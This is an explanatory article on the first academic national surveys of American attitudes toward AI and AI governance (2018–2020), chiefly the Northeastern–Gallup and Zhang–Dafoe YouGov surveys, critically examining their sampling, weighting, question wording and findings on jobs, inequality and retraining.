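# Academic national surveys of American attitudes toward AI governance, 2018 to 2020

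## Who ran the surveys and how

Between 2018 and 2020, universities published the first large national surveys of what Americans think about artificial intelligence (AI) and AI governance, meaning the rules, institutions and practices that steer how AI is developed and used. Most of the evidence from those years comes from two surveys. Northeastern University in Boston commissioned one from the polling company Gallup, and two political scientists at a research centre in Oxford ran the other through the online polling firm YouGov. Both teams surveyed people more than four years before ChatGPT appeared, so few respondents had ever talked to an AI system more capable than Siri or Alexa.

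The Northeastern–Gallup survey came first. Gallup posted out a questionnaire of 58 questions and collected answers from 3,297 adults between 15 September and 10 October 2017. Northeastern University and Gallup published the results as *Optimism and Anxiety* (2018). The launch took place in Washington on 31 January, and according to Northeastern University's *Northeastern, Gallup release findings from national AI survey* (2018), the university's president, Joseph Aoun, used it to discuss how colleges should prepare students for AI, the subject of his new book *Robot-Proof*. That is to a large extent the subject of the survey too. Many of the questions concern job loss, retraining and who should pay for it, and only a few deal with government. The university gave its own announcement the headline *Higher education must change to prepare Americans for artificial intelligence revolution*, which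 leaves little doubt about what it wanted to learn. (Whether a sponsor's aims shaped the questions matters most when people cite the answers in favour of regulation.)

YouGov conducted the Oxford survey, which took governance as its starting point, among 2,000 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published the results in January 2019 in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Zhang was then a doctoral candidate at Yale, and Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Two philanthropic funders, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, paid for the research. Zhang and Dafoe had run a pilot in July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

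Zhang and Dafoe expected public opinion to shape AI policy eventually, as it had shaped American policy on immigration, trade and climate change. They wanted to learn what the public thought before that happened, and where it needed educating. They chose breadth over depth and called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive", a fair description. A conference paper from the same data, Zhang and Dafoe (2020), *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, focused on policy problems and trust in institutions.

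### Why universities began asking

Pollsters had asked Americans about AI before, but usually about one use at a time. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and Dafoe point to separate studies of autonomous weapons, fairness in algorithms and facial recognition. The results of such studies are hard to compare because differences in the numbers may come from the wording, so nobody can tell which problem the public would rather see dealt with first. A few broader surveys existed, among them the European Commission's 2017 Eurobarometer and a Pew Research Center survey on automation. Zhang and Dafoe added a set of 13 policy problems, which they called governance challenges, and asked the same questions about each.

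In *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter written after the survey, Zhang (2021) also argues for surveying the public on principle, because the public is a major stakeholder in the technology and should have a voice in decisions about it. She adds the practical reason that surveys help predict how people will vote and what they will buy.

Firms and think tanks did most of the other polling. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list kept by a research group, includes an online poll of 2,200 people by the commercial pollster Morning Consult in 2017. Brookings, a Washington think tank, polled 1,535 internet users in May 2018, then 2,021 in June and 2,000 in August, when the topic was AI in warfare. It weighted all three polls only by gender, age and region, not by education or race. Google donated the polling platform for the May survey,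 though Brookings states that the donation did not influence the questions or findings. Pew Research Center's *AI and the future of humans* (2018) reports a "non-scientific canvassing" of experts, which cannot substitute for a survey of the public.

Two more university surveys ran in early 2020. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2020), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports on 2,700 adults whom YouGov surveyed in February and March, with funding from the university's research office. A 2026 Wisconsin report with the same title (Eom, Mackey and colleagues) shares several of its authors. University of Delaware researchers supervised the other 2020 survey, *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence*, which ran from 17 to 27 March.

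### Gallup's mail sample

Gallup drew addresses from the US Postal Service's list of households. Within each household it chose the adult with the next birthday, a simple way to select someone at random rather than survey whoever opens the mail. Each envelope contained the questionnaire in both English and Spanish, and Gallup sent a series of postcards reminding people to return it.

Gallup then weighted the answers, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matched the population on gender, age, education, race, Hispanic ethnicity and region. The people who filled in the form and mailed it back were older and better educated than the country. Only 461 of the 3,297 respondents (14%) were between 18 and 35, while people aged 18 to 37 made up 35% of the Oxford sample, which YouGov had matched to census data. Each young respondent to Gallup therefore had to count as two or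 more people. Nearly half of Gallup's respondents (1,586) held a bachelor's degree, compared with 31% of the Oxford sample.

Gallup lists 2,871 respondents, 87% of the total, as employed. That seems high, since the Oxford figure is 48% and a sample with so few young people should include many retirees. The number may include everyone who answered the questions about jobs, whether or not they had one, but that is a guess, and Gallup does not explain the figure in its statement of methods. Results "among workers" therefore deserve some caution.

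### YouGov's matched sample

YouGov draws on an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys online. To approximate a national sample, it uses sample matching, which means picking panel members who resemble the people in a random sample of the population. YouGov did this in four steps for the Oxford survey.

1. YouGov built the target, or sampling frame, from the 2016 American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly survey of households. It split the people in that survey into groups and drew at random within each group, using the Census Bureau's own weights.
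2. It interviewed 2,387 panel members and matched them down to 2,000 on gender, age, race and education. The other 387 interviews fell away.
3. It pooled the 2,000 with the frame and ran a logistic regression to estimate, from age, gender, race, years of education and region, how likely a person with given traits was to belong to the frame. This estimate is the propensity score. YouGov cut the scores into ten bands, each holding a tenth of the frame, and weighted the respondents so that each band held a tenth of them as well. If, say, only 8% of respondents fell into a band, each of them would count as 1.25 people.
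4. Finally it adjusted the weights to the 2016 presidential vote and to every combination of gender, four age groups, four racial groups and four levels of education. That makes 128 combinations for 2,000 people, or about 16 people in each on average.

The matching left little for the weights to correct. The share of respondents who reported no background in computing was 63.2% before weighting and 63.7% after. In the report's topline tables, which give the share of respondents who chose each answer, the weighted and unweighted figures seldom differ by more than two percentage points.

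### What "nationally representative" means here

Zhang and Dafoe describe their survey as nationally representative, and Gallup describes its own as a random sample of US adults, but the two surveys used different sampling methods.

A random mail sample gives nearly every household in the country a roughly known chance of selection, which allows the pollster to calculate sampling error. The main risk is non-response. People who ignore the survey may differ from those who answer it, and weighting corrects only for differences related to the traits used in the weights. Someone who finds AI interesting is presumably more likely to answer 58 questions about it. The size of this problem depends on the response rate, which Gallup does not give in its statement of methods. The method also misses anyone without a listed address and anyone who reads neither English nor Spanish.

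Someone who never joined a volunteer panel has no chance of being selected, so the claim to represent the nation depends on assuming that a panel member answers much like a non-member of the same gender, age, race, education, region and vote. This is a reasonable assumption for many political questions, and weighting by 2016 vote, which Gallup did not do, guards against a sample that leans too far to one party. The assumption is weaker for questions about AI. Everyone on an online panel uses the internet, and people who take surveys for fun or small rewards may well be more at ease with technology than their neighbours. The weights would not correct for that. If the panel had too many programmers, for instance, the sample would probably also have too many people with a degree in computer science or engineering, of whom there were 195, and Zhang and Dafoe found that such people view AI more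 favourably than others do. Any error is therefore likely to overstate enthusiasm for AI, though nobody has measured its size in this survey.

### How many people answered each question

The Oxford survey had 2,000 respondents, but many of its questions went to only some of them. To cover many topics without tiring people, Zhang and Dafoe showed each person a random selection of items, such as five of the 13 governance challenges and five of the 15 organisations that might develop AI. Between 597 and 730 people rated each organisation. They also ran experiments that randomly varied the wording respondents saw, to measure how it affected their answers. The experiment on whether AI needs careful management split the sample into three groups of 656, 667 and 677, and the one on the meaning of technical terms split it into four groups of about 500.

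(For organisations that might *manage* AI, the text again gives 15, but the questionnaire lists 13, and the 13 counts in the tables, which run from 713 to 827, add up to exactly 10,000, five for each respondent. So 13 is evidently right.)

The smaller numbers matter for the margin of error. For a share *p* among *n* people in a simple random sample, the margin at the usual 95% level of confidence is

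1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and it is largest when *p* is one half. With *n* = 2,000 this comes to 1.96 × √(0.25 / 2,000) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points either way. With *n* = 650 it comes to 1.96 × √(0.25 / 650) = 0.038, or 3.8 points. A gap between two items that different groups of 650 people rated has to exceed roughly five points before it means much.

These margins of error are slightly too small, because unequal weights make a sample less precise, as if it were smaller. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), a later poll of the same size, has a stated margin of 2.6 points instead of the 2.2 given by the simple formula, equivalent to a sample of about 1,400 people. The same adjustment would raise 3.8 points to about 4.6. Gallup's published margins already include this effect. They are 2 points for the whole sample and 6 for the 461 youngest adults, where the simple formula would give 4.6.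 For the Oxford panel, any margin of error assumes that the matching worked, and no formula accounts for the chance that volunteers differ from other people.

Subgroup samples for a single item can be very small. The Oxford sample included 176 people aged 73 or older, and on average about 68 of them saw each governance challenge. This gives a margin of error of 12 percentage points even before weighting.

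### Planned analysis and "don't know"

Before analysing the answers, Zhang and Dafoe registered their plan on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research. Pre-registration makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the most striking one, though it doesn't guard against badly worded questions. The main exception to the plan was a test of whether trust in institutions predicts support for developing AI, which they added later and describe as exploratory in their 2020 paper.

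Almost every Oxford question offered "I don't know" as an answer, and many people chose it. The topline tables show those answers separately. For averages and regressions, however, Zhang and Dafoe replaced each "don't know" or missing answer with the average of the other answers. Where more than a tenth of the answers were "don't know" or missing, they also added a variable to the analysis to mark them. They based this approach on a Columbia University laboratory's standing rules for handling data.

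For example, respondents rated their confidence in the Partnership on AI, an association of tech companies, academics and civil society groups, from 0 (none) to 3 (a great deal). Nearly 19% did not know or skipped the question. The average among the rest was about 1.39, between "not too much" and "a fair amount", and the replacement rule gives that score to everyone who had no opinion. This leaves the average unchanged but makes the standard deviation about a tenth smaller. It also makes the sample appear to contain 780 opinions when only 634 people gave one. As a result, the standard error of the average is about a fifth too small. Differences between groups also tend to shrink, because everyone without a view gets the same number regardless of group. The rule is harmless where few people chose "don't know", but less so for obscure organisations, and it visibly affected the forecast for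 2028 of machines that outperform people. GovAI has put the data and code on the Harvard Dataverse, a public repository, so anyone can try another treatment.

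## What respondents understood by "artificial intelligence"

Opinions about AI are hard to interpret without knowing what respondents took "AI" to mean. Early in the Oxford survey, before offering any definition, Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned each respondent one of four terms (artificial intelligence, automation, machine learning or robotics) and asked which of ten technologies, if any, used it. Respondents could select any number of technologies, which appeared in random order with "None of the above" always last. According to Zhang and Dafoe, all ten use AI or machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

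The table gives the percentage of each group who ticked each product.

| Product | AI (493 people) | Automation (513) | Machine learning (508) | Robotics (486) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social robots that interact with humans | 64 | 64 | 59 | 62 |
| Virtual assistants (Siri, Alexa) | 63 | 67 | 59 | 45 |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56 | 68 | 53 | 60 |
| Smart speakers (Amazon Echo) | 55 | 61 | 47 | 36 |
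| Drones without a human controller | 53 | 65 | 49 | 58 |
| Industrial robots | 40 | 65 | 37 | 68 |
| Facebook photo tagging | 36 | 44 | 35 | 21 |
| Google Search | 36 | 52 | 45 | 22 |
| Google Translate | 29 | 45 | 33 | 20 |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28 | 45 | 38 | 18 |

People who got the term "AI" ticked 4.6 of the ten products on average. Most of them chose things that talk or move about by themselves. Only about a third chose Google Search, which many of them presumably used every day, while nearly two thirds chose social robots, which few can ever have met. (The low figure for industrial robots is easier to defend, since many factory robots simply repeat movements that an engineer has programmed.)

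The choice of term made a real difference. For each product, Zhang and Dafoe tested whether the share of people who ticked it varied with the term. Ten tests give chance ten opportunities to produce a false result, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by ten and accepted only *p*-values below 0.005. Nine products passed. The exception was social robots, which about six in ten people ticked whatever the term. (Zhang and Dafoe's appendix describes these tests as showing that respondents think the technologies "are used" in the products. They show only that the answers differed from term to term.)

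Respondents ticked an average of 5.8 products as using "automation", the most of any term, and 4.1 as using "robotics", the fewest. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that people underestimate how common these technologies are in everyday products, but some respondents overestimated the use of robotics. Forty-five percent thought that virtual assistants such as Siri, which are software, use robotics.

Machine learning is a branch of AI, so any product that uses machine learning also uses AI, and respondents should have ticked each product at least as often for "AI" as for "machine learning". Yet 38% of those asked about machine learning said that Netflix and Amazon recommendations use it, while only 28% of those asked about AI said that they use AI. Google Search shows the same gap of about ten points. With some 500 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than six points.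 Some people seem to accept that Netflix learns what they like without thinking of this as artificial intelligence.

### Why people ticked so few products

Zhang and Dafoe suggest inattention, lack of awareness and something called the "AI effect" as possible explanations.

The evidence for inattention is good. Nobody needs to know anything about technology to connect "robotics" with "industrial robots", but only 68% of the people asked about robotics ticked that box, and only 62% ticked social robots. Zhang and Dafoe also checked whether the time a person took over the whole survey predicted the number of products ticked. The median time was 13 minutes. (The mean was 105, presumably because some people left the survey open and came back to it.) In their regression, the number of products rises by 0.14 for every minute a person took and falls by 0.14 for every minute between that person's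 time and the median. For the group asked about AI, the estimate is

products ticked = 3.58 + 0.14 × time − 0.14 × |time − 13|

Someone who took 13 minutes would tick an estimated 3.58 + 1.82 = 5.4 products, and someone who rushed through in five would tick 3.58 + 0.70 − 1.12 = 3.2. Above 13 minutes, the estimate stays at 5.4 however long the person took. Zhang and Dafoe define inattention as spending too little or too much time on the survey, but in their estimates only people who rushed ticked fewer products. Carelessness may not fully explain this, since people who know little about AI have less to think about and may finish sooner.

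Inattention lowers all the figures but can't explain the differences between them, because the products came in random order and a careless respondent was as likely to skip social robots as Google Translate. For a rough correction, suppose that the 32% who failed to connect industrial robots with robotics were not reading and ticked nothing, and that the group asked about AI contained the same share of such people. Dividing the AI figures by 0.68 then gives about 94% for social robots, 52% for Google Search and 41% for recommendations among attentive respondents. Even with this generous correction, most attentive respondents did not tick the recommendations.

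Lack of awareness may explain some of the rest. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2017 Morning Consult poll in which nearly half of Americans said they were unfamiliar with AI, and a British survey from the same year in which only 9% had heard of "machine learning". If Americans were no more familiar with that term, most respondents asked about it must have inferred an answer from the two words, yet they selected as many products as the group asked about AI. People often answer survey questions about which they have no opinion. Americans rated their own knowledge higher in a survey by Northeastern University and Gallup, in which 64% of white-collar and 51% of blue-collar workers claimed an "excellent" or "good" understanding of AI.

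Zhang and Dafoe asked all respondents about their background in computing immediately after this experiment, but their analysis does not compare people with computer science or engineering degrees with everyone else. That comparison would have been a more direct test of awareness, but a weak one, because only about 50 of the 195 people with these degrees would have received the term "AI".

The question also lacked a "don't know" option, unlike almost every other question in the survey, so an empty box could mean that the respondent thought the product did not use AI or had no idea. Zhang and Dafoe write that a majority "assume" that Google Search, Google Translate, photo tagging and recommendations do not use AI, but the responses can't distinguish that assumption from not knowing.

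### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling something AI once it works and everybody has it. Zhang and Dafoe cite the writer Pamela McCorduck for the idea, and it fits the bottom of the table well, since search, translation and recommendations had all been around for years by 2018. It fits less well higher up. Gallup found that 47% of Americans used an assistant such as Siri on their phones and only 22% had one in their homes, such as Alexa. If familiarity wore the label away, phone assistants should have suffered more than smart speakers. In the Oxford survey, 63% ticked virtual assistants and 55% smart speakers. (The two overlap, since Alexa is the software inside the Amazon Echo, so the gap of eight points may say more about how carefully people read than about what they believe.)

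A single survey can't really test the AI effect, which is the idea that people change their minds over time about what counts as AI. A researcher would have to ask about the same product before and after it became common. The Oxford figures would fit equally well if most people had never thought of Google Translate as AI.

In a 2021 chapter, Zhang offered another reading of the same data, observing that respondents were more likely to call a product AI if it could interact socially with humans, as virtual assistants and social robots can. She connected this with a 2018 British survey in which 42% described AI as computers doing things that resemble human thought and 25% mentioned robots. In a survey of eight countries, 24% described AI as "futuristic", and many of them referred to science fiction. People in those countries learned about AI mainly from social media, television reports, and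 films and TV shows.

Her reading explains why so many more respondents ticked a talking assistant than a translation program, but not why more than half of the group ticked driverless cars and drones, which don't converse. Perhaps people look for a machine that visibly does something a person would otherwise do, like driving or answering a question, and overlook software that works out of sight. That would explain all five products at the top of the table, but it is a guess made after seeing the results, and the experiment was not designed to test it.

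### How Gallup counted AI users

Against this background, one of Gallup's best-known results looks odd. Gallup announced in March 2018 that 85% of Americans already used AI. The figure comes from questions about six kinds of product that Gallup classed as having "elements" of AI:

- navigation apps, such as Google Maps (84%)
- streaming services, such as Netflix and Spotify (72%)
- digital assistants on smartphones (47%)
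- ride-sharing apps, such as Uber (32%)
- home assistants, such as Alexa (22%)
- smart home devices, such as thermostats that learn (20%)

The survey counted anyone who used at least one of six products as a user of AI. By that definition 85% were users, but 84% used navigation apps, and the other five products together added only one percentage point. The 85% figure therefore mostly measures the use of navigation apps. Among adults aged 18 to 35, 94% used one, compared with 66% of those over 65.

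Gallup's figures on product use don't show whether people knew they were using AI. Frank Newport, Gallup's editor-in-chief, said at the time that AI had become part of most Americans' lives "whether they know it or not". The Oxford results suggest that many did not know. Gallup found that 72% used streaming services, with Netflix given as an example, but only 28% of the Oxford group ticked film and book recommendations as AI. Zhang and Dafoe's ten products did not include navigation apps, so their survey doesn't show how many people thought of Google Maps as AI.

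Northeastern University and Gallup define AI in the introduction to their report as "computers, robots or other technology that can accomplish tasks humans can do", and that can also learn and do things humans may be unable to do. The New Straits Times (2018), which carried a story on the findings, acknowledged that the definition might feel "overly broad". Whether respondents saw it matters more for their answers, but this is unclear from the report, which does not include the questionnaire. If they saw it, they had robots in mind from the start; otherwise each used their own definition, and the Oxford experiment is the best available guide to what that was. The difference matters for the survey's most personal question about AI, which asked how it had affected the respondent's life so far, because a person who thinks of maps and Netflix is answering a very different question from a person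 who thinks of Alexa or a robot.

Many Americans were still using AI without realising it after these surveys. According to iHeart's *AI Poll Finds Most People Don't Realize They're Using It* (2025), a later Gallup survey estimated that 99% of Americans had used a product with AI in the past week and that about two thirds of them had not realised it. The rise from 85% to 99% does not show a trend, because the later survey asked about different products, including social media, and defined AI differently, as Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they're using AI* (2025) shows. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes the public as knowingly using AI tools at scale for the first time, and calls AI a "varied and shifting concept" for survey researchers. Respondents since ChatGPT probably mean something different by "AI" than respondents in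 2018 did, so comparing their answers is risky.

### The definition in the Oxford survey

After the experiment and the question about computing, Zhang and Dafoe defined AI for all respondents as "computer systems that perform tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence", and added that AI can do so "without explicit human instructions". Like Gallup's, this definition compares machines with people, as the public also tends to do. In a 2019 survey that Zhang cites, however, 72% of AI researchers favoured definitions based on mathematical problem solving and technical function.

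Below the definition, each person saw five current uses of AI, drawn at random from a list of 14. Two of the 14 were medical uses, diagnosing diseases such as skin cancer and predicting who is at risk of disease. Others included blocking spam, translating over 100 languages, detecting plagiarism, spotting abusive messages and playing computer games. The most worrying items were probably identifying people from their photos, predicting what they will buy, and helping to run factories and warehouses, but even those were worded neutrally. The list did not mention weapons, police work or hiring decisions. It also left out driverless cars, although more than half of the group asked about AI had just ticked them.

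By the time respondents said whether they supported or opposed the development of AI, Zhang and Dafoe had changed many people's idea of it, which very likely raised support. Someone who had pictured a talking robot now had a spam filter and a cancer test to think about. Four of the 14 uses (translation, search, photos and film recommendations) closely matched products that most people had left unticked a few minutes earlier.

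Drawing the examples at random solves only part of the problem. There are 2,002 ways to choose five items from 14, nearly one for each respondent, so no single example can have swayed the overall result much. But every set came from the same mild list, which included no autonomous weapons. Each respondent had a 60% chance (1 − 792/2,002) of seeing at least one of the two medical uses, since 792 of the sets contain neither.

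There is still a good case for giving a definition. Without one, some people would have judged robots and others search engines, and the average of their answers would not have measured opinion of any one thing. The survey also contained wording that could have lowered approval. The phrase about acting without human instructions may have alarmed some people. At the start of the survey, 573 respondents also rated the likelihood of "harmful consequences" of AI, described as widespread harm to humans, the economy and the environment, as one of several global risks. That item was shown to respondents at random, so anyone can use the published data to check whether it lowered support later on. The effect of the definition can't be checked this way because Zhang and Dafoe showed it to everyone.

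## Expected effects on life and work, and who should respond

Most of Gallup's respondents expected AI to bring a great deal of change, whatever they took "AI" to mean. The table lists the main results on this from Northeastern University and Gallup, with what each question covered and who answered it.

| What the question asked | Answer | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI will "fundamentally change the way people" work and live in the next ten years | 76% agree or strongly agree | All adults |
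| Whether the impact on work and life will be "mostly positive, mostly negative or neither positive nor negative" | 77% mostly or very positive | The 76% who expected fundamental change |
| Whether "an increase in the use of artificial intelligence" will create or eliminate more jobs in the US, or make no difference | 73% eliminate more | All adults |
| Whether AI "will widen the gap between the rich and poor" | 63% agree | All adults |
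| How worried people are about their job "being eliminated as a result of new technology, automation, robots or artificial intelligence" | 23% very or somewhat worried | Workers |

Gallup's 77% covers only people who expected a fundamental change, though even Zhang and Dafoe quote it as the opinion of Americans in general. Of all adults, 59% (0.76 × 0.77) expected such a change and thought it would be for the better. The answer options may also have raised the figure. The question mentions a neutral answer, but the matching column in the results is headed "No impact", and fewer than 0.5% of respondents are in it. If the form used that wording, people who had just predicted a fundamental change could hardly choose it, which left them with positive or negative. The Oxford question on support for developing AI had both a neutral answer and a "don't know", so its 41% does not conflict with Gallup's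 77%.

### Society, the economy and oneself

Most Americans expected AI to do good, most expected it to destroy jobs, and most workers thought their own job was safe. A person could reasonably hold all three views, since they concern society, the economy and oneself.

Of the adults surveyed, 59% expected AI to bring a fundamental change for the better and 73% expected a net loss of jobs, so at least 32% must have expected both. Someone might, for example, expect better medicine and cheaper goods from AI and still think it will eliminate jobs. The results don't show how people who held both views weighed the good against the harm.

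A net loss of jobs also need not affect most workers. If AI eliminated one job in ten and created none, the 73% who expected a net loss would be right, and nine workers in ten would keep their jobs. Gallup reports the same 73% for workers as for all adults, so at least half of all workers (73 + 77 − 100) expected a net loss and were not worried about themselves.

The wording doesn't explain why so few people feared for their own job, because the question covered new technology, automation and robots as well as AI, and should if anything have drawn more worry than a question about AI alone. People can think they are likely to lose their job without worrying about it, but Gallup found much the same when it asked about likelihood in separate research. There, 72% thought it unlikely that they would lose their job to new technology in the next 20 years.

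Northeastern University and Gallup conclude that some workers may be underestimating the threat. This conclusion depends more on forecasts than on the survey. They cite an estimate that as many as 47% of American jobs are at risk, and if that proved even roughly right, far more than 23% of workers should be worried. They also point out that Americans tend to be more positive about their own lives than about the country. Still, 23% is high compared with the 8% of employed adults in an April 2017 Gallup poll who thought they were likely to be laid off in the next 12 months.

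People were just as positive about AI in their own lives. Some 79% thought it had affected them mostly or very positively so far, and 74% expected this to be true in ten years. But only about a quarter thought they were likely to use a fully self-driving car, and 20% would have been comfortable sharing the road with self-driving trucks.

### Differences by education, job and party

| Percentage who | Degree | No degree | White collar | Blue collar |
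|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected a positive effect on work and life* | 82 | 74 | 78 | 68 |
| Thought AI had been good for their own life so far | 89 | 74 | 87 | 73 |
| Expected more jobs lost than created | 72 | 74 | 71 | 82 |
| Expected a wider gap between rich and poor | 66 | 62 | 66 | 59 |
| Worried about their own job (workers only) | 15 | 28 | 19 | 26 |

*Among those who expected fundamental change.

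People with and without degrees made almost the same forecast for the country's jobs, but those without a degree were nearly twice as likely to worry about their own. This is good evidence that people judged the national outlook separately from their own prospects, and that graduates expected the job losses to fall on others.

The comparison by type of job is less reliable. Gallup counted 490 respondents as blue-collar and 1,121 as white-collar, which leaves 44% of its employed respondents in neither group. Its blue-collar category also includes clerical and office workers. With so few blue-collar respondents, the gap in worry (26% to 19%) is barely larger than chance might produce. The gap on jobs in general (82% to 71%) is more reliable. By industry, the share expecting a net loss ran from 90% among people in repair, maintenance and manufacturing to 61% among those in education and science.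 Northeastern University and Gallup describe the highest figures as fear of losses in the respondents' own industries, but the question was about jobs nationwide.

The groups otherwise most favourable to AI were the most pessimistic about inequality. Graduates and white-collar workers were slightly more likely than others to expect a wider gap between rich and poor, as were people aged 18 to 35 (69%, against 60% of those aged 36 to 50). Politics may explain part of this, since 71% of liberals expected a wider gap, compared with 60% of conservatives. Worry about one's own job differed little by party, with 19% of Republicans, 23% of Democrats and 27% of independents reporting it.

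Gallup also asked the people who expected a net loss which of 12 sectors would lose jobs first, and let them choose several. The most common choice was manufacturing or construction (62%), then retail (55%) and transportation (52%). The least common was law and public policy (9%).

### The Oxford question on jobs

For the Oxford survey, Zhang and Dafoe adapted a question on the same subject that the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research, had asked in eight surveys between 1983 and 2003. The original question asked whether people agreed that "computers and factory automation will create more jobs than they will eliminate". Zhang and Dafoe replaced "computers and factory automation" with "automation and AI". Because the original statement gave no date, they also randomly assigned each respondent one of four versions: the statement with no time frame, or with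 "in 10 years", "in 20 years" or "in 50 years" at the end.

| Time frame | People | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) | Don't know (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 484 | 27 | 49 | 24 |
| 10 years | 510 | 21 | 53 | 26 |
| 20 years | 497 | 22 | 52 | 26 |
| 50 years | 509 | 22 | 54 | 24 |

The answers hardly moved, and formal tests found no significant difference between the time frames. Zhang and Dafoe call this puzzling. If AI takes over more and more human tasks, people ought to grow more pessimistic the further ahead they look. With some 500 people in each group, however, the experiment could only reliably pick up a shift of about nine percentage points or more. It argues against a large rise in pessimism between 10 and 50 years and can't rule out a small one. (Zhang and Dafoe's replacement rule for "don't know" answers should hardly affect these tests, because it shrinks the differences and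 the standard errors in the same proportion.)

Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may expect upheaval in the first ten years, before institutions adapt and the labour market settles. That would fit with how soon respondents expected machines to outperform people. Alternatively, many respondents may have given their general opinion of robots and jobs. Each saw only one version, so nobody had to compare ten years with fifty, and the time frame was only three words at the end of a sentence. Asking everyone about all three time frames, as Zhang and Dafoe did when asking for forecasts of machine intelligence, would have been a better test.

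Since 2003, agreement with the statement had fallen by 12 points and "don't know" answers had risen by 18, while disagreement stayed at roughly its historical level. Zhang and Dafoe offer three possible reasons: the new wording, the move from telephone to online surveys (which produces more "don't know" answers in some but not all studies), and a real change in opinion. Excluding "don't know" answers in both years roughly halves the fall in agreement, so at least part of the fall reflects uncertainty rather than new pessimism.

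The Oxford survey's respondents also appear less pessimistic than Gallup's. When the question gave no time frame, 49% disagreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate, whereas 73% of Gallup's respondents predicted a net loss. Much of the difference comes from "don't know" answers, a category absent from Gallup's results, but the optimistic answer was also nearly twice as common in the Oxford survey, at 27% against 14%. The question format may have contributed to this. Gallup's respondents chose between three outcomes, while Oxford's agreed or disagreed with an optimistic statement, and some people tend to agree with any statement they are given (acquiescence). Pessimists outnumbered optimists in both surveys, but the margin depends heavily on how the question is worded.

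### New technology against immigration and offshoring

Gallup also asked people which was the greater threat to American jobs over the next ten years. According to Gizmodo, which printed the full question, the choices were "immigration and offshoring, that is jobs or companies moving overseas" and new technology, automation, robots or AI. People chose new technology by 58% to 42%.

Answers varied most by party. Democrats chose technology by 67% to 33% and independents by 57% to 43%, while Republicans chose immigration and offshoring by 52% to 48%. (One sentence in Gallup's article reverses the Republican figures, but the article's table matches the full report.) White-collar and blue-collar workers differed by three points, and people with and without degrees by four.

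Workers were also about twice as likely to worry that technology would take their job (23%) as that an immigrant would (12%). The gap was small among Republicans (19% for technology and 17% for immigrants) and larger among Democrats (23% and 9%).

The first question treats immigration and offshoring as one threat, so a factory worker who feared that the plant would move to Mexico had to give the same answer as someone who wanted fewer immigrants. At one point, Northeastern University and Gallup even leave out offshoring and describe the 42% as people who saw the greatest threat in "immigration". A later survey asked about the two separately and found very different results.

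### Retraining

Fifty-one percent of workers agreed that they would need more training or education to find another job at a similar salary if technology took theirs, and 27% disagreed. Gallup found that 43% were confident of getting that training or education, 25% were not, and the rest were in between. Confidence fell with age, from 52% among workers under 36 to 34% among those aged 51 to 65. Workers without a degree were more worried than graduates about losing their job to technology, and fewer of them were confident of getting the training or education they would need (37%, compared with 53% of graduates).

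Nearly half of workers (49%) would have preferred training from an employer. Another 37% chose a college or university course, with 21% preferring to take it in person and 16% online. Blue-collar workers favoured employers much more than white-collar workers did (59% to 41%). Only 22% of graduates thought their education had prepared them well or very well to work with AI. Americans were almost evenly divided on what workers should learn, with 51% for "hard" skills such as maths and coding and 49% for "soft" skills such as teamwork and creativity.

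Asked who should pay for retraining, with several answers allowed, people named:

- employers (61%)
- the federal government (50%)
- unions and industry or trade bodies (37%)
- state government (35%)
- workers themselves (27%)
- local government (23%)
- colleges and universities (14%)

Northeastern University and Gallup correctly conclude that a clear majority wants employers to pay. But the survey listed employers as a single option and split government into three levels. At least 50% of people chose one or more levels of government, and that share may well have been higher than the 61% who chose employers.

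They also argue that universities must play a key part in retraining and should work with employers to offer courses in the workplace. This may be sensible, but it is the sponsor's argument, and most of the workers surveyed wanted something other than a university course.

### The 2019 follow-up

Northeastern University and Gallup's *Facing the Future* (2019) extended the survey to Canada and the United Kingdom. Between April and June 2019, Gallup surveyed 4,394 Americans, 3,049 Canadians and 3,208 British adults online. Gallup chose people at random instead of accepting volunteers, but the switch from paper to online makes changes since 2017 hard to interpret.

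The share of Americans who expected a net loss of jobs had barely changed, at 71%, compared with 61% in Canada and 60% in the UK. Only 17% of American workers worried about their own job, down from 23%, while 37% of Canadian and 34% of British workers did. Northeastern University and Gallup could not explain why American workers were less worried, since workers in all three countries were about equally likely to report that their employer had cut jobs because of new technology.

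The follow-up treated offshoring and immigration as separate threats. According to Northeastern University's *New Northeastern-Gallup poll* (2019), majorities in all three countries saw the outsourcing of jobs abroad as a greater threat than AI. Northeastern University reported elsewhere that both men and women rated AI as a greater threat than immigration. Opinion may have changed after 2017, when technology ranked as a greater threat than the two combined, but the format also changed. In 2019 people could express worry about each threat instead of having to choose one.

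Americans differed from Canadian and UK residents on who should help make lifelong learning more affordable. For Northeastern University and Gallup's *U.S., U.K. and Canadian residents call for a unified skills strategy*, respondents were told that many people might need help to pay for lifelong learning, then asked, "Who should be responsible for helping make this kind of education more affordable?" In the US, 73% said employers, while 64% in Canada and 62% in the UK said government.

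Few people were happy with what anyone was doing already. In the US, 78% thought that government was not doing enough for lifelong learning, 75% had the same complaint about higher education and 71% about large businesses. British and Canadian respondents were somewhat milder, and a narrow majority of Canadians thought that higher education was doing enough. The American answers are hard to read as a plain preference for the private sector, because more people found fault with government for doing too little than with business. (An even larger majority, 95%, agreed that training throughout a career matters more than a single advanced degree. Hardly anyone would disagree with that, so the figure reveals little.)

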